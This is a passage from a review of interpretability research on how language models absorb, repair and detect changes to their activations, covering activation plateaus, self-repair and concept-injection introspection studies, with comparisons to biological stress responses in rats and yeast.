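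Heimersheim also lost some confidence in his and Mendel's finding that moves towards another real activation leave the plateau sooner than random moves. Giglemiani and colleagues found a difference even when the random targets had the same mean and covariance as real activations. On average, the output changed fastest after a move of about 21 units towards a real activation and 26 units towards a random one. The random-difference directions in the 2026 study are a stricter control because they come from real activations and differ from contrastive directions only in lacking a shared concept. Their exponent was 2.05, so covariance alone is unlikely to explain the results for contrastive directions.

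### Ignoring, diluting and cancelling a change

A plateau can occur even if no later layer corrects the perturbation. Suppose a perturbation adds a vector of length 3 to a residual stream of length 10, and later layers add enough to bring the stream to a length of 100. The perturbation shrinks from 30 per cent of the stream's length to 3 per cent, although nothing has removed it. Saturation can also hide a perturbation. A unit that outputs zero for any negative input still outputs zero when its input rises from −4 to −1. Active correction requires a later layer to write a vector that opposes the perturbation.

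In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the source of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. They interpolated between two prompts while holding the outputs of either the attention heads or the MLPs at their averages. MLPs are blocks of neurons that process each token's vector separately. Fixing the attention outputs had little effect, but fixing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus completely. The plateaus also became flatter with each successive layer, so no single layer produces the effect.

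Layer normalization wasn't necessary for the plateaus. They were almost identical in a version of GPT-2 Large that other researchers had fine-tuned to work without it, although other parts of the model might have taken over its role. The experiment with fixed MLP outputs can't distinguish saturation from active correction, because if many neurons stay constant near each prompt and switch in between, their outputs will produce two plateaus and a jump even if no neuron opposes the change.

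In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found more direct evidence that layers oppose one another. They compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers tended to add partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. This pattern was absent early in training and appeared during pretraining.

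To test whether one layer causes the next to oppose it, researchers scaled the first layer's contribution to the next layer's input from zero to twice its normal size. The larger the contribution, the more the next layer opposed it. They also estimated how the next layer responds to small changes in different directions, and found that it corrects only some of them. They examined the 50 directions in which the first layer's contribution was strongest, which together accounted for at least 15 per cent of its variance. In many of these directions, the response was close to −1, which nearly cancels a change. In others, it was near 0.5, which enlarges the change by about half.

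This is active cancellation, but it doesn't meet the definition of a regulated response. It happens on nearly every token of ordinary text. Patrawala and colleagues think layers may routinely produce several features, and the next layer then removes the wrong ones. Active cancellation also can't be the general cause of plateaus, because they did not find it in GPT-2, where other researchers have repeatedly found plateaus.

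Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, tested whether activations return to their usual path after a much larger displacement. They recorded the path of one prompt's activations through Llama 3.1 8B and reduced it to two dimensions. They then moved the activations to points on a two-dimensional grid and followed them through later layers. Activations displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to return towards the original path, while those displaced at layer 0 or layer 31 often ended up far from it. Layer 31 is the model's last, so activations displaced there had almost no chance to return.

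The activations' return suggests that the middle layers can reduce some displacements, but the evidence is limited. Two vectors can be close in the plane but far apart in the model's other 4,094 dimensions. Moving an activation to a grid point also erased everything outside the plane, and the researchers warn that the model may respond differently to subtler changes. They didn't identify any component that brings the activations back.

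### Self-repair after a component is removed

Later layers can also make up for a missing contribution. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) studied this after removing whole layers, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) in individual attention heads. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the logit of the correct next token. If the head normally adds 0.5 directly to that logit, but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

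They found such self-repair in many heads across several model families, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the original loss, so the model's prediction improved after the replacement.

Layer normalization explains part of the repair. If replacing a head's output changes the normalization factor from S to S′, and no later component responds, the change in the logit is

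(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔD,

where ΔD is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose the logit is 15, ΔD is −0.5, and the residual stream becomes slightly shorter, so that S/S′ is 1.02. The remaining signals are scaled up, which adds 0.30, and the lost contribution now counts for −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as approximate.

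This part of self-repair is passive. No component has to detect the loss, and the repair can be a side effect of the experiment. The same normalization arithmetic can also be part of a learned, regulated mechanism, as when entropy neurons lengthen the residual stream to lower confidence.

Another part of the apparent repair comes from components that normally offset the one removed. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls from 0.3 to 0. This drop is 0.7 smaller than the head's direct effect of 1, and the difference looks like repair even though the neuron has only stopped offsetting the head.

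McGrath and colleagues separate this kind of erasure from true self-repair with a simple model, y = x + f, where x normally has the value u. In erasure, f is always −x, so y is zero whether or not x is removed. In self-repair, f is normally zero but becomes u when x is missing, so y stays at u. Removing x leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but another component replaces the missing value only in self-repair.

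Some attention heads seem to act as backups. In a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right name, certain later heads copy the name when researchers remove the earlier heads that normally do so. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a signal to copy the name stays in the residual stream until some head acts on it. The backup heads would be responding to that signal rather than to the removal of the earlier heads, which fits the fact that they sometimes copy names in ordinary text too.

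### Tests that separate the causes

The explanations for a small change in output predict different things inside the model, so researchers can test them separately.

| Explanation | What happens inside the model | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | The perturbation stays the same size while the stream grows | Measure its absolute length in later layers |
| Normalization | The remaining signals become larger or smaller | Hold the normalization factor at its undisturbed value |
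| Saturation | The outputs of later neurons barely change | Compare those outputs with and without the perturbation |
| Cancellation | Later layers write an opposing vector | Hold their outputs at undisturbed values and see whether the perturbation survives |
| Backup | Another component supplies the missing signal | Remove the suspected backup as well |

Evidence of cancellation or backup would not establish a common pathway, because different components could be responsible each time. Findings on self-repair give some reason to expect this. When Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M, a few neurons in the final MLP often did much of the repair, but which neurons did so varied by prompt. No neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 per cent of the tokens with the most repair.

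## How language models detect that their activations were changed

Some language models can report that a researcher has changed their activations. Researchers study this with concept injection, in which they add a vector for a concept to the model's activations and ask whether it detects an injected thought. If vectors for very different concepts lead to the same report through the same components, that would be evidence of a common pathway. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for these components in Gemma3-27B, an open-weight model with 62 layers.

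### How the test works

Macar and colleagues made their vectors with Lindsey's subtraction method. For "bread", they used the prompt "Tell me about bread" and, as the control, the average activation for 100 unrelated words. They multiplied the vector v by a strength α before adding it to the residual stream h at a chosen layer:

h ← h + αv.

The researchers usually injected concept vectors at layer 37 with a strength of 4, which gave the best results, and ran 100 trials for each of 500 concepts. The average cosine similarity between two vectors was only 0.03, so the injections pushed the activations in many different directions.

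Researchers tell the model in a prompt that they can inject "thoughts" into its "mind" and will do so on half the trials. They then ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. Another language model grades the replies and counts incoherent ones as failures.

The detection rate is the share of injected trials in which the model claims to detect something. It must be compared with the false-positive rate, the share of normal trials in which the model makes the same claim, because a model that always answers "yes" has a detection rate of 100 per cent. The pretrained base version of Gemma3-27B claimed to detect a thought in about 40 per cent of injected trials and 42.3 per cent of normal ones, so its claims did not indicate whether a thought had been injected. The chat version detected 38.2 per cent of injections on average and had no false positives.

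That zero depends on the prompt's wording. Macar and colleagues measured it with trial numbers 1 to 10, but found that the label "Trial 30" reliably made the model claim to detect apples.

Detection also varied greatly between concepts. The model detected 55 of them in at least 90 per cent of trials and 63 in none. It always detected "garlic" and never detected "silk" or "irony". In one trial with "irony", it denied any injection but compared itself to a character in a philosophical joke. An injected vector can therefore influence what a model writes even if the model doesn't report it.

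Naming the concept is easier to explain than detecting the injection. Adding a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely. But the vector has no obvious connection to the idea of an injected thought, so some further computation has to make the model answer "yes" in response to the change.

### Evidence carriers and gates

To find where this happens, Macar and colleagues replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average from normal runs. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP reduced detection the most, from 39.0 to 24.2 per cent. That MLP was also the only component whose output clearly raised detection when they copied it from an injected run into a normal one. They found no single attention head that mattered, and disabling a whole layer of attention heads had little effect.

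They then examined the MLPs with transcoders, separate networks that imitate an MLP using a large set of features. For each feature, they calculated how strongly it pushed the model towards answering "Yes" or "No". They selected the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "No" and called them gates. The top-ranked gate is in layer 45, and in ordinary text it is active just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no".

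Many gates are most active when there is no injection. Their activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add the concept vector or subtract it, so a graph of activity against injection strength looks like an upside-down V.

Evidence carriers are features in earlier layers that become more active as the injection gets stronger and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different carriers. Some carriers for "granite" respond to geological terms in ordinary text, and some for "constellations" respond to astronomy. Others are less specific and respond to exclamations or informal changes of subject. The carriers are most common in layer 38, just after the injection, while the gates are in layers 45 to 61.

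Carriers that each respond to one direction can together produce the upside-down V. For example, let s be the injection strength, with negative values for a subtracted vector. One carrier's activity is max(0, s), another's is max(0, −s), and the gate's is 3 minus their sum, or zero if that is negative. The gate's activity is then 3 without an injection, 1 at a strength of 2 or −2, and 0 at 4 or −4. If carriers for many other directions suppress the same gate, it will react to injections along all of those directions. The model would then seem to have a general detector, even though each carrier detects only one kind of change.

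Macar and colleagues tested this account on 100 concepts. They reset features to their normal values during an injection, and copied feature values from injected runs into normal runs. The table gives the resulting detection rates.

| Features changed | Reset during an injection | Transplanted into normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 gates | Fell from 39.5% to 10.1% | At most 25.1% |
| About 441,000 evidence carriers | Fell from 38.6% to 13.8% | About 10.5% |
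| 200 features that push towards "Yes" | No meaningful change | Near zero |

The gates are necessary for most of the detection and partly sufficient to produce it. No small group of carriers has a comparable effect. Resetting all the carriers roughly doubled the top gate's activity during an injection, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 in six example concepts. This also happened with "monuments", which the model never detected, so an injection can partly suppress a gate without the model reporting it.

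The account is still incomplete. If the carriers work by suppressing the gates, transplanting all the carriers should have about as much effect as transplanting the gates, but it had less than half the effect. Transcoders only approximate the MLPs, and the interventions changed activations only at the last token of the prompt, so the experiments may have missed part of the pathway. The top gate's activity also has a correlation of only −0.23 with detection, so that gate alone explains about 5 per cent of the variation.

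The circuit in Gemma resembles the default "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both produce a negative answer unless other features suppress it. Those features respond to signs of familiarity in Claude and to evidence of an injection in Gemma.

### Many directions and one answer

Detection could be simpler than this if the model detected any concept whose vector pointed far enough along a single direction in activation space. Macar and colleagues tested this by comparing 242 concepts that the model detected in at least 32 per cent of trials with 258 that it detected less often. They computed the difference between the two groups' average vectors and split each concept vector into a part along that difference and a remainder. They then swapped one part at a time between the groups.

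| Concepts | Original detection | After swapping the part along the direction | After swapping the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

If the direction decided everything, swapping the remainder would have made no difference. Instead, both parts mattered about equally.

Macar and colleagues also injected the difference between two concept vectors, taken in either order (for example, "trees" minus "bread" or "bread" minus "trees"). The two differences point in opposite directions, so a detector that used a single linear direction could respond to at most one. The model detected both differences in 23.3 per cent of 1,000 pairs of often-detected concepts, but in 3.2 per cent of pairs of rarely detected concepts. A gate whose activity decreases on both sides of zero would explain how the model can detect both, and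 the lower rate for rarely detected concepts suggests that the model is more sensitive along some axes than others.

The varied injections may still converge on one direction in later layers. Macar and colleagues describe work by Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned models to notice injected vectors. Their best model detected 95.5 per cent of injections of concepts it had not been trained on, with no false positives. In the fine-tuned models, successive layers rotated the injected vectors towards a shared detection direction.

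It would be trivial for responses to different perturbations to converge at the final choice between "Yes" and "No", so convergence in earlier layers is more informative. But Rivera and Africa trained their models specifically for detection, and that training may have created the shared direction. Their result therefore doesn't show that ordinary chat models have one.

### Whether injection just makes a model say "Yes"

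Models normally answer "No" when asked about injected thoughts. An injection might therefore raise the detection rate by making the model more likely to answer "Yes" to any question. Macar and colleagues report that Godet found signs of this in Mistral-22B in 2025. Injecting a vector shifted the model's answer towards "Yes" by a similar amount when the question was about an injected thought and when it was whether 1 + 1 = 3.

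Lindsey's control questions did not show such an effect in Claude, but results for larger open-weight models are more mixed. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They found little general bias towards "Yes" on plain questions, but a much larger bias when they worded the questions like the injection prompt. With an injection of strength 6 at layer 30, Qwen's output in 29 per cent of trials included a claim that it felt as though it had hands. When asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, Qwen answered "yes" in 16.3 per cent of its coherent replies.

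At many layers, Qwen was also as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore looked more closely at settings where it rarely reported one in another model. In those settings, it always reported its own injections more often than it agreed with the false statements. But at layer 30 its detection rate averaged 53.9 per cent across all injection strengths, so a tendency to accept the prompt's premise could account for a good part of that rate.

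The models' intermediate layers also give evidence against a general bias towards "Yes". Lederman and Mahowald used the logit lens, which applies the final layer to earlier activations, to estimate which answer was more likely at each depth. Even in trials where the models answered "No", an injection often made the ratio of "Yes" to "No" in the middle layers 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection, before later layers lowered the ratio. On ordinary questions whose answer is "No", an injection lowered the ratio instead.

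The gate experiments only partly address the objection. They show that features promoting "Yes" don't drive detection in Gemma3-27B, but suppressing features that promote "No" could also make the model more likely to say "Yes" in general. The top gate is active before many kinds of "no" answers, so it might affect unrelated questions too. Researchers could test this by copying the gates' values from a run with an injection into a run where the model is asked whether 1 + 1 = 3. If the model still answers "No", the suppression is specific to questions about its own state.

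### Reporting where the change occurred

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the model a prompt that lists ten labelled words, and either inject a concept vector at one of the words or change nothing. Instead of "Yes" or "No", the model has to answer with the label of the affected word or with "none". They read the answer from the logits for the first output token, so the model has no earlier text of its own to draw on, and the test needs no grader.

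They tested Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B with six sets of labels. On average, the models named the right position in 54, 44 and 66 per cent of injected trials, compared with 10 per cent for random guesses among the positions. They correctly answered "none" in 89, 63 and 88 per cent of normal trials. Llama's results need the most caution because it reported a change in 87 per cent of normal trials when the labels were digits in random order.

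The injected vectors were three to six times as long as the activations at the chosen word, far larger than the changes that later layers absorb on an activation plateau.

Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads with different roles. They call one group gate heads because these heads affect whether the model reports a position at all. An algorithm selected 32 gate heads from the middle layers of each model, between 3 and 4 per cent of all its heads. Replacing these heads' outputs in normal runs with their outputs from an injected run made the model report positions more often. Restoring their normal outputs during an injection made it answer "none" more often.

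The other group, one or two router heads in a single later layer, helps select the position. When Zou and colleagues redirected these heads' attention to a different word, that word's position became the model's most common answer.

They then combined the two interventions in a normal run. They gave the gate heads the outputs those heads had produced under an injection at one position, and gave the router heads the outputs they had produced under an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate heads' position in 3 to 5 per cent. When the gate heads kept their normal outputs, giving the router heads their outputs from an injected run did not fully restore the reports. Reporting a change and locating it therefore depend on partly separate components in all three model families.

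These gate heads differ from the gates Macar and colleagues found in Gemma3-27B, which are MLP features that promote "No" until an injection suppresses them. Macar and colleagues found no important individual heads. The tasks may explain some of the difference, because Zou and colleagues inject the vector at an earlier word, so attention heads have to carry the information to the end of the prompt. Zou and colleagues also searched only among attention heads. Their selection is not unique, since in each model the heads chosen for turning reports on and those chosen for turning them off had only 16 to 18 of 32 in common.

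### Detecting a change without knowing its content

If a model's report of a change is a general response to disturbance, the model might detect that something has changed without identifying what. Lederman and Mahowald found this pattern in both models they tested. Qwen's highest rates at any layer were 53.9 per cent for detecting an injection and 13.9 per cent for correctly naming the concept. Llama's were 31.7 and 12.9 per cent.

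The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8 per cent of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. Even excluding "apple", the guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had partial access to the content, one would expect related guesses, such as "stone" for "granite", to be more common than "apple".

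Lederman and Mahowald ran three further tests of whether detection and naming depend on the same process:

- They replaced the model's initial "Ok." with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. It caused no false positives in normal trials.
- They stopped the injection at the end of the prompt instead of continuing it while Qwen wrote its reply. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often, especially after injections in later layers.
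- They measured how soon Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, and correct ones after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

They conclude that detection is content-agnostic, and that models name the right concept mainly because the injection makes them likely to talk about it. Gemma3-27B did better at naming. For the concepts it usually detected, it gave the correct name in about two thirds of the cases where it detected them. But Macar and colleagues also found that detection and naming depend on largely different layers. When they made the model begin its reply by saying that it had detected a thought, resetting the gates reduced correct naming much less, from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent.

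Some changes are more likely than others to trigger a content-agnostic report. Gemma3-27B gave the same kind of answer for every concept it detected, but its detection rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the concept. Zou and colleagues found a possible reason in the gate heads when they compared concepts that the models located accurately with concepts that the models located poorly. The accurately located concepts changed the heads' inputs by only 8 to 22 per cent more in the main direction of change, but the heads were 20 to 80 per cent more sensitive to that direction. Detection therefore seems to depend more on the direction of a change than on its size.

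### Altered prompts and altered activations

In the standard test, the model's internal state is unusual only in trials with an injection. A model could therefore do well by detecting that something is unusual, even if it can't tell a change to its activations from a strange prompt. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separated these possibilities by adding trials with a strange prompt and no injection. These prompts tell the model that it is obsessed with a concept and must bring it up in every response.

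At first, the models could choose only between an injection and no injection. Gemma-3-27B never claimed an injection in normal trials. It claimed one in 10.9 per cent of trials with a real injection and in 48.5 per cent of trials with the obsessive prompt. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B also mistook such prompts for injections.

Gemma's low detection rate may be partly due to the experimental setup. Singh and colleagues told the models to begin their answers with a number, and Macar and colleagues found that a rigid answer format suppresses detection in this model. Singh and colleagues also injected at a much earlier layer, after a search that did not include layer 37.

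They then added the altered prompt as a third option. The table shows how Llama-3.1-70B classified the trials with one version of the instructions.

| What the researchers did | Model answered "nothing" | Model answered "injection" | Model answered "altered prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Used the obsessive prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

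The model usually detected that something had happened after an injection, but it attributed the change to the prompt almost as often as to the injection. It may have been weakly able to tell the two apart. When it reported any manipulation, it identified the cause as an injection in 52 per cent of cases after a real injection and in 38 per cent after the obsessive prompt. The results varied greatly between concepts, so this difference could be unreliable.

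Singh and colleagues conclude that these reports reflect sensitivity to something unusual rather than introspection, which they define as requiring a model to represent its own internal states as internal states. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeded a certain length could detect many injections without representing its states in this way. Zou and colleagues define introspection more broadly, so detecting an internal anomaly can be part of it if the report depends causally on the internal change.

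A generic anomaly detector would be an important finding about shared responses even if it weren't introspection, because it would mean that unusual text and direct changes to the activations lead to the same report. But Singh and colleagues compared only the models' answers in this experiment, so it shows a common outcome at most. The model can also read the obsessive prompt, and when "injection" and "nothing" are the only options, "injection" may be a reasonable interpretation of a text that says the model can't stop thinking about apples. To show a common pathway, researchers would have to reset the gates during the obsessive prompt and see whether the false reports disappear.

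### Why random directions rarely trigger a report

Zou and colleagues found strong evidence against a detector that responds to any disturbance. They replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length and ran 180,000 trials per model. The table compares the results with those for concept vectors when the labels were digits in their usual order.

| Model | Concept vector: correct position | Random vector: correct position | Random vector: any position | No injection: any position |
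|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 0.8% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 6.7% | 24.9% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 6.7% |

Injecting random vectors produced no more reports than injecting nothing. The gap between concept vectors and random ones is somewhat exaggerated, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that the models located best, but did not select among the random vectors. They also chose the layer and strength that worked best for concepts. These choices don't explain why such large random changes had no effect on the reports. Random vectors can sometimes trigger a report at other settings. In Lindsey's test, Claude Opus 4.1 detected some of the longer ones.

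The models may report a change when a concept is strongly active where it doesn't belong. This would explain why random vectors rarely trigger a report even though they change the activations a lot, and why an obsessive prompt triggers false reports without directly changing the activations. An injected "bread" vector and a text about an obsession with bread would both activate features for bread. A random vector, spread over many features, might not activate any of them enough to suppress the gates. The concept-specific evidence carriers in Gemma3-27B fit this explanation, but no experiment described here tests it directly.

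Unusual text that doesn't emphasize any concept, such as misspelled words or sentences in random order, could help test whether a model detects anomalies in general or only misplaced concepts. Only a general anomaly detector should respond to such text. Zou and colleagues ran a related control in which they injected nothing and replaced one of the ten words with the name of the concept or with a random word. The models named the replaced position in at most about 11 per cent of trials. But the original words were already arbitrary, so a different word would hardly have stood out.

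### How training produces the reports

Chat models seem to acquire reliable detection during post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Macar and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from several stages of training. The base version had many false positives, as did the version after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers. False positives fell to nearly zero only after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one.

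They trained the supervised version themselves on 5,000 such pairs to find out what mattered in this stage. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, so a model that can't tell injected trials from normal ones scores about zero.

| Training | Detection rate minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 points |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 points |
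| DPO with better and worse answers randomly swapped | +0.6 points |
| DPO with all the pairs reversed | −21.8 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the better answers | −13.5 points |

Models learned to detect the changes by comparing better and worse answers during training, and exposure to good answers alone was not enough. No single subject area in the training data was necessary. Models trained without the safety, coding or mathematics examples, for instance, could still tell injected trials from normal ones.

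The data came from a general collection of preferences about answers, so detection was probably a by-product of learning when to say "No". The gates fit this explanation because, in the base version of Gemma3-27B, the top gate's upside-down V was much weaker and resetting individual components had no meaningful effect on detection. Macar and colleagues did not find out how preference training creates the gates.

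Language models can detect changes to their activations better than they do after ordinary post-training. Macar and colleagues used 400 concepts to train a single vector, which they added to Gemma3-27B's activations in every trial. On 100 other concepts, the vector raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points without causing any false positives. The layers that mattered for detection stayed largely the same, so the researchers think the vector mostly amplifies existing components and makes the model more likely to report what those components detect.

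### Reporting a change without coping with it

Gemma3-27B has a common pathway for reporting injected concepts. Many different vectors suppress the same group of gates, resetting the gates removes most of the reports, and transplanting their values produces some reports without an injection. This causal evidence is stronger than the evidence for most of the candidates in image classifiers, but it covers one kind of perturbation in one model. The experiments with gate and router heads make it more likely that other models have similar pathways, though not that they have the same one.

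The pathway also meets part of the definition of a regulated response, because an injection activates the evidence carriers and suppresses the gates. But there is no evidence that this helps the model, for example by preventing the injected concept from influencing the answer.

The available examples give little sign that detecting an injected concept helps a model resist it. When Gemma3-27B detected "garlic", it described the thought as a "slightly pungent little fellow", so the concept was still shaping its words. According to Zou and colleagues, Rivera and Africa found that detecting an injection is separate from resisting it. A model trained to notice injected vectors may therefore still be steered by them.

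The reports also depend on how the question is worded. When Macar and colleagues asked Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B only whether they noticed anything unusual, without mentioning injections, detection fell and false positives rose. A mechanism for coping with perturbations would have to work during ordinary tasks, when nobody asks about injected thoughts. Researchers could test for one by injecting irrelevant concepts while a model solves arithmetic problems, then resetting the gates to their normal values. If the model made more mistakes after the reset, that would show the pathway does more than produce reports.

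## How biological stress responses work and how networks differ

Gemma's gates react to many different injected concepts, but they don't seem to help the model resist any of them. In living cells, many kinds of disturbance switch on the same responses, which help the cell. Biologists needed decades to identify these responses, partly because the first experiments on animals showed only that different injuries lead to similar symptoms.

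### One syndrome from many kinds of harm

Hans Selye reported those experiments in 1936 in a short letter, *A Syndrome Produced by Diverse Nocuous Agents*. He exposed rats to cold, surgery, spinal injury, extreme exercise, or non-lethal doses of drugs such as adrenaline, morphine and formaldehyde. The rats developed the same symptoms whatever he had done to them, so he concluded that they were responding to "damage as such".

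In the first stage, 6 to 48 hours after the injury, the thymus, spleen and liver shrank, body temperature fell, and sores formed in the stomach and intestine. Selye called this the general alarm reaction. From 48 hours onwards, the adrenal glands grew much larger, while general growth and milk production stopped. He suggested that the pituitary gland, which controls several other glands, had switched from making growth hormones to making hormones that the body needs more in an emergency. Rats that continued to receive small doses became resistant, and their organs returned almost to normal. After one to three months, however, they lost this resistance and died with symptoms like those of the first stage.

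These observations established a common outcome but not a common pathway. Selye suspected that injured tissues start the syndrome by releasing histamine or a similar substance. Later researchers instead traced much of the general response to two hormonal systems, which Armario, Labad and Nadal describe in *Focusing attention on biological markers of acute stressor intensity*. In one, the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, makes the pituitary gland release the hormone ACTH, which makes the outer part of the adrenal glands release cortisol in humans or corticosterone in rats. In the other, the inner part of the adrenal glands releases adrenaline and noradrenaline.

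### Fear as a hidden common cause

In a 1968 review, John Mason argued that many earlier experiments had also put the animals in strange surroundings, so fear or novelty could have caused the hormonal response whatever the physical treatment was. When he later exposed animals to heat or fasting without distress or novelty, their pituitary and adrenal glands did not necessarily respond. Gradual heating even lowered their adrenal hormone levels. A 1951 study of rowers fits his argument. After a race, the rowers had fewer of a type of white blood cell, which was then a standard sign of stress, but so did the coxes and coaches, who hadn't rowed.

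Experiments on networks face the same problem. Concept injections and obsessive prompts, for example, may trigger the same reports only because both activate a concept where it doesn't belong. Researchers could use Mason's method to test this by applying each disturbance without the suspected shared property and checking whether the response remains.

### Different hormones for different stressors

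Pacak and colleagues (1998) tested Selye's idea in *Heterogeneous Neurochemical Responses to Different Stressors*. They reasoned that if all stressors trigger the same response, differing only in intensity, stress hormones should always rise in the same proportions. They measured ACTH, adrenaline and noradrenaline in rats after blood loss, insulin, formaldehyde, cold or immobilisation.

The proportions of the three hormones differed between stressors. Relative to ACTH, cold raised noradrenaline a lot, insulin raised adrenaline a lot, and blood loss raised both only a little. Immobilisation raised all three strongly. The proportions also changed with the dose. Increasing the blood loss from 10 to 25 per cent raised the ACTH response more than fivefold but only doubled the adrenaline response. Increasing the concentration of formaldehyde from 1 to 4 per cent doubled the ACTH response but raised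 the adrenaline response more than fourfold. Pacak and colleagues concluded that each stressor has its own signature in the brain and in the hormones.

A shared signal could change the proportions of two hormones, because each can respond to it along a different curve. If a signal of strength s raises one hormone by 10s and another by s², doubling s doubles the first response and quadruples the second. Armario and colleagues report such a difference in real hormones, with corticosterone leveling off at moderate intensities while ACTH continues to rise. But a single signal that raises every hormone can't make one stressor produce more noradrenaline and less adrenaline than another. The results for cold and insulin suggest this pattern, though comparing each hormone only with ACTH can't establish it.

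Different stressors can share some effects and differ in others. In *Specific hormonal and neurochemical responses to different stressors*, Lenox, Kant and Sessions (1980) exposed rats to five minutes of cold or immobilisation. Corticosterone rose and growth hormone fell in both groups, but prolactin rose twofold after cold and more than tenfold after immobilisation. Prolactin also rises with a stressor's intensity, so part of this difference may be because immobilisation was more severe.

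Armario and colleagues describe a compromise that fits these results. The body first responds to a challenge such as cold or infection in a way specific to that challenge, then adds a general hormonal response if the first isn't enough. Adrenaline and noradrenaline prepare the body for a burst of activity, while cortisol or corticosterone helps it recover and remember the situation. This general response isn't a reliable sign of harm. According to *Understanding Stress*, offering rats food activated the same hormonal system as restraining them. The response may prepare an animal for any strong stimulus, good or bad.

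### The yeast response from signal to effect

Biologists can test causes more directly in single cells by deleting proteins that might carry out a response. One of the best-studied examples is the environmental stress response of baker's yeast, which Audrey Gasch and her colleagues described in 2000. Gasch (2026) reviews the later experiments in *Twenty‐Five Years of the Environmental Stress Response*.

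The original study compared gene activity during heat shock, starvation, high salt or sugar concentrations, and chemical damage. A large set of genes responded in much the same way to these conditions. In the current list, 283 genes become more active and 596 become less active. The first group includes genes for repairing and destroying damaged proteins, storing energy and limiting damage from oxidation. The second group mostly supports growth, including the production of ribosomes, the structures that make proteins. Larger doses of a stress usually cause larger changes. Returning the cells to good conditions doesn't trigger the response, so the cells are reacting to worsening conditions and not just to change.

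The main route from signal to effect has four steps:

1. In good conditions, two signalling systems that promote growth, PKA and TORC1, attach phosphate groups to the proteins Msn2 and Msn4. This keeps Msn2 and Msn4 inactive and outside the nucleus.
2. Many kinds of stress quickly lower the activity of PKA and TORC1, and enzymes remove the phosphate groups.
3. Msn2 and Msn4 enter the nucleus, bind to DNA and increase the activity of many defence genes.
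4. Two other proteins, Dot6 and Tod6, enter the nucleus by the same mechanism and reduce the activity of genes for building ribosomes.

More specific sensors work alongside this route. The HOG1 pathway responds to osmotic stress, such as high salt, and another pathway responds to DNA damage. Many of these pathways also affect Msn2 and Msn4, and each switches on additional genes of its own. Specific regulators, such as Yap1 during oxidative stress or Hsf1 during heat shock, further boost some of the common defence genes. No single pathway therefore controls the general response, and cells adjust it to each stress.

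Gasch considers the stress response an active one, although some researchers suspected it was only a by-product of slow growth. Cells that have already stopped growing still respond to sudden stress, and some very slow-growing mutants don't show the response at all. Similar outputs from a network can likewise be a by-product of lost signal. An equivalent experiment on a network would start with an input that contains no useful signal, such as a blank image, and test whether a further disturbance still triggers the suspected response.

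Reducing the activity of growth genes probably helps the cell make defence proteins. In a fast-growing cell, most ribosomes are already busy, many of them making proteins for growth. Mutants without Dot6 and Tod6 keep producing the instructions for ribosome-building proteins during salt stress. These instructions keep occupying ribosomes, and the mutants make their defence proteins later than normal cells do. The normal cell's shift from growth to defence resembles Selye's suggestion that the pituitary gland stops making growth hormones in an emergency to make others, although the mechanisms are unrelated.

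### Convergence in bacteria and mammals

A cell can also combine many stresses into one signal by detecting an effect they share. The bacterium *E. coli* makes a small molecule called ppGpp at its ribosomes, and the amount depends on how fast the ribosomes are assembling proteins. This molecule reduces the activity of growth genes and promotes the production of defence proteins. A stress that slows protein assembly can therefore trigger this response even if the cell has no specific sensor for it.

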